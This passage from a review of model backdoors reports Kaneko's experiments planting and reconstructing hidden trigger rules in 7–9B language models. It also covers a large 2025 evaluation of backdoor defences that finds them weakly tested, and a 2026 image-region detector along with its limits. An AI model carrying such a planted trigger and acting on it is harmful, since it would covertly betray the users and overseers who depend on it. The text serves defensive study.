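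Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

The theorem requires the defender to have examples already labelled as triggered or not, so it doesn't solve the detection problem. It also excludes attacks that choose poisoned inputs to carry extra information about the rule. Kaneko claims only that, once a defender has suitable examples, reconstructing the rule is no harder than planting it.

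When the attacker controls the training process, a developer can try to check that process. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that the training ran correctly, but the proofs would also have to cover the random numbers. For backdoors written directly into a model's parameters, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends controlling where model files come from and checking them for later changes.

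### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Published tests give a limited picture of how well defences work. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (November 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

Results on small datasets often didn't carry over to other datasets. On the thousand-class version of ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, kept attack success at or below about 1% while maintaining useful accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). But on CIFAR-100 it left models with about 13% accuracy on clean images, even when there was no poison to remove. Filters that remove outliers usually preserved accuracy but often left the backdoor working. With 20% of CIFAR-100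 poisoned, attacks succeeded 95% of the time on average after filtering with spectral signatures.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have produced better results. But a developer facing an unknown attack would have little basis for tuning.

Most of the papers they reviewed also didn't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2024, that almost all evaluations omitted the rate of false alarms on clean models. If natural features can resemble triggers, that rate is one of the most important numbers to report.

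*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) presents a detector that examines inputs while the model is in use and needs neither the training data nor the model's parameters. The detector divides each image into regions, paints over one region at a time with plausible content, and runs the model again. If the model's answer changes, the detector treats that region as suspicious. It then paints over all the suspicious regions and uses the model's answer for the cleaned image.

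Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 97.9% to 3.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 85.8%. Triggers that vary with the image were harder to remove and still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that painting over the main object can also change the answer, so their method skips regions above a size limit, normally a quarter of the image. The method therefore assumes that triggers are small and relevant objects are large, although they describe it as free of assumptions about the trigger's shape. A small tennis ball in a photograph correctly labelled "tennis ball" could fall below the limit, and the detector would then paint over the object that makes the label correct.
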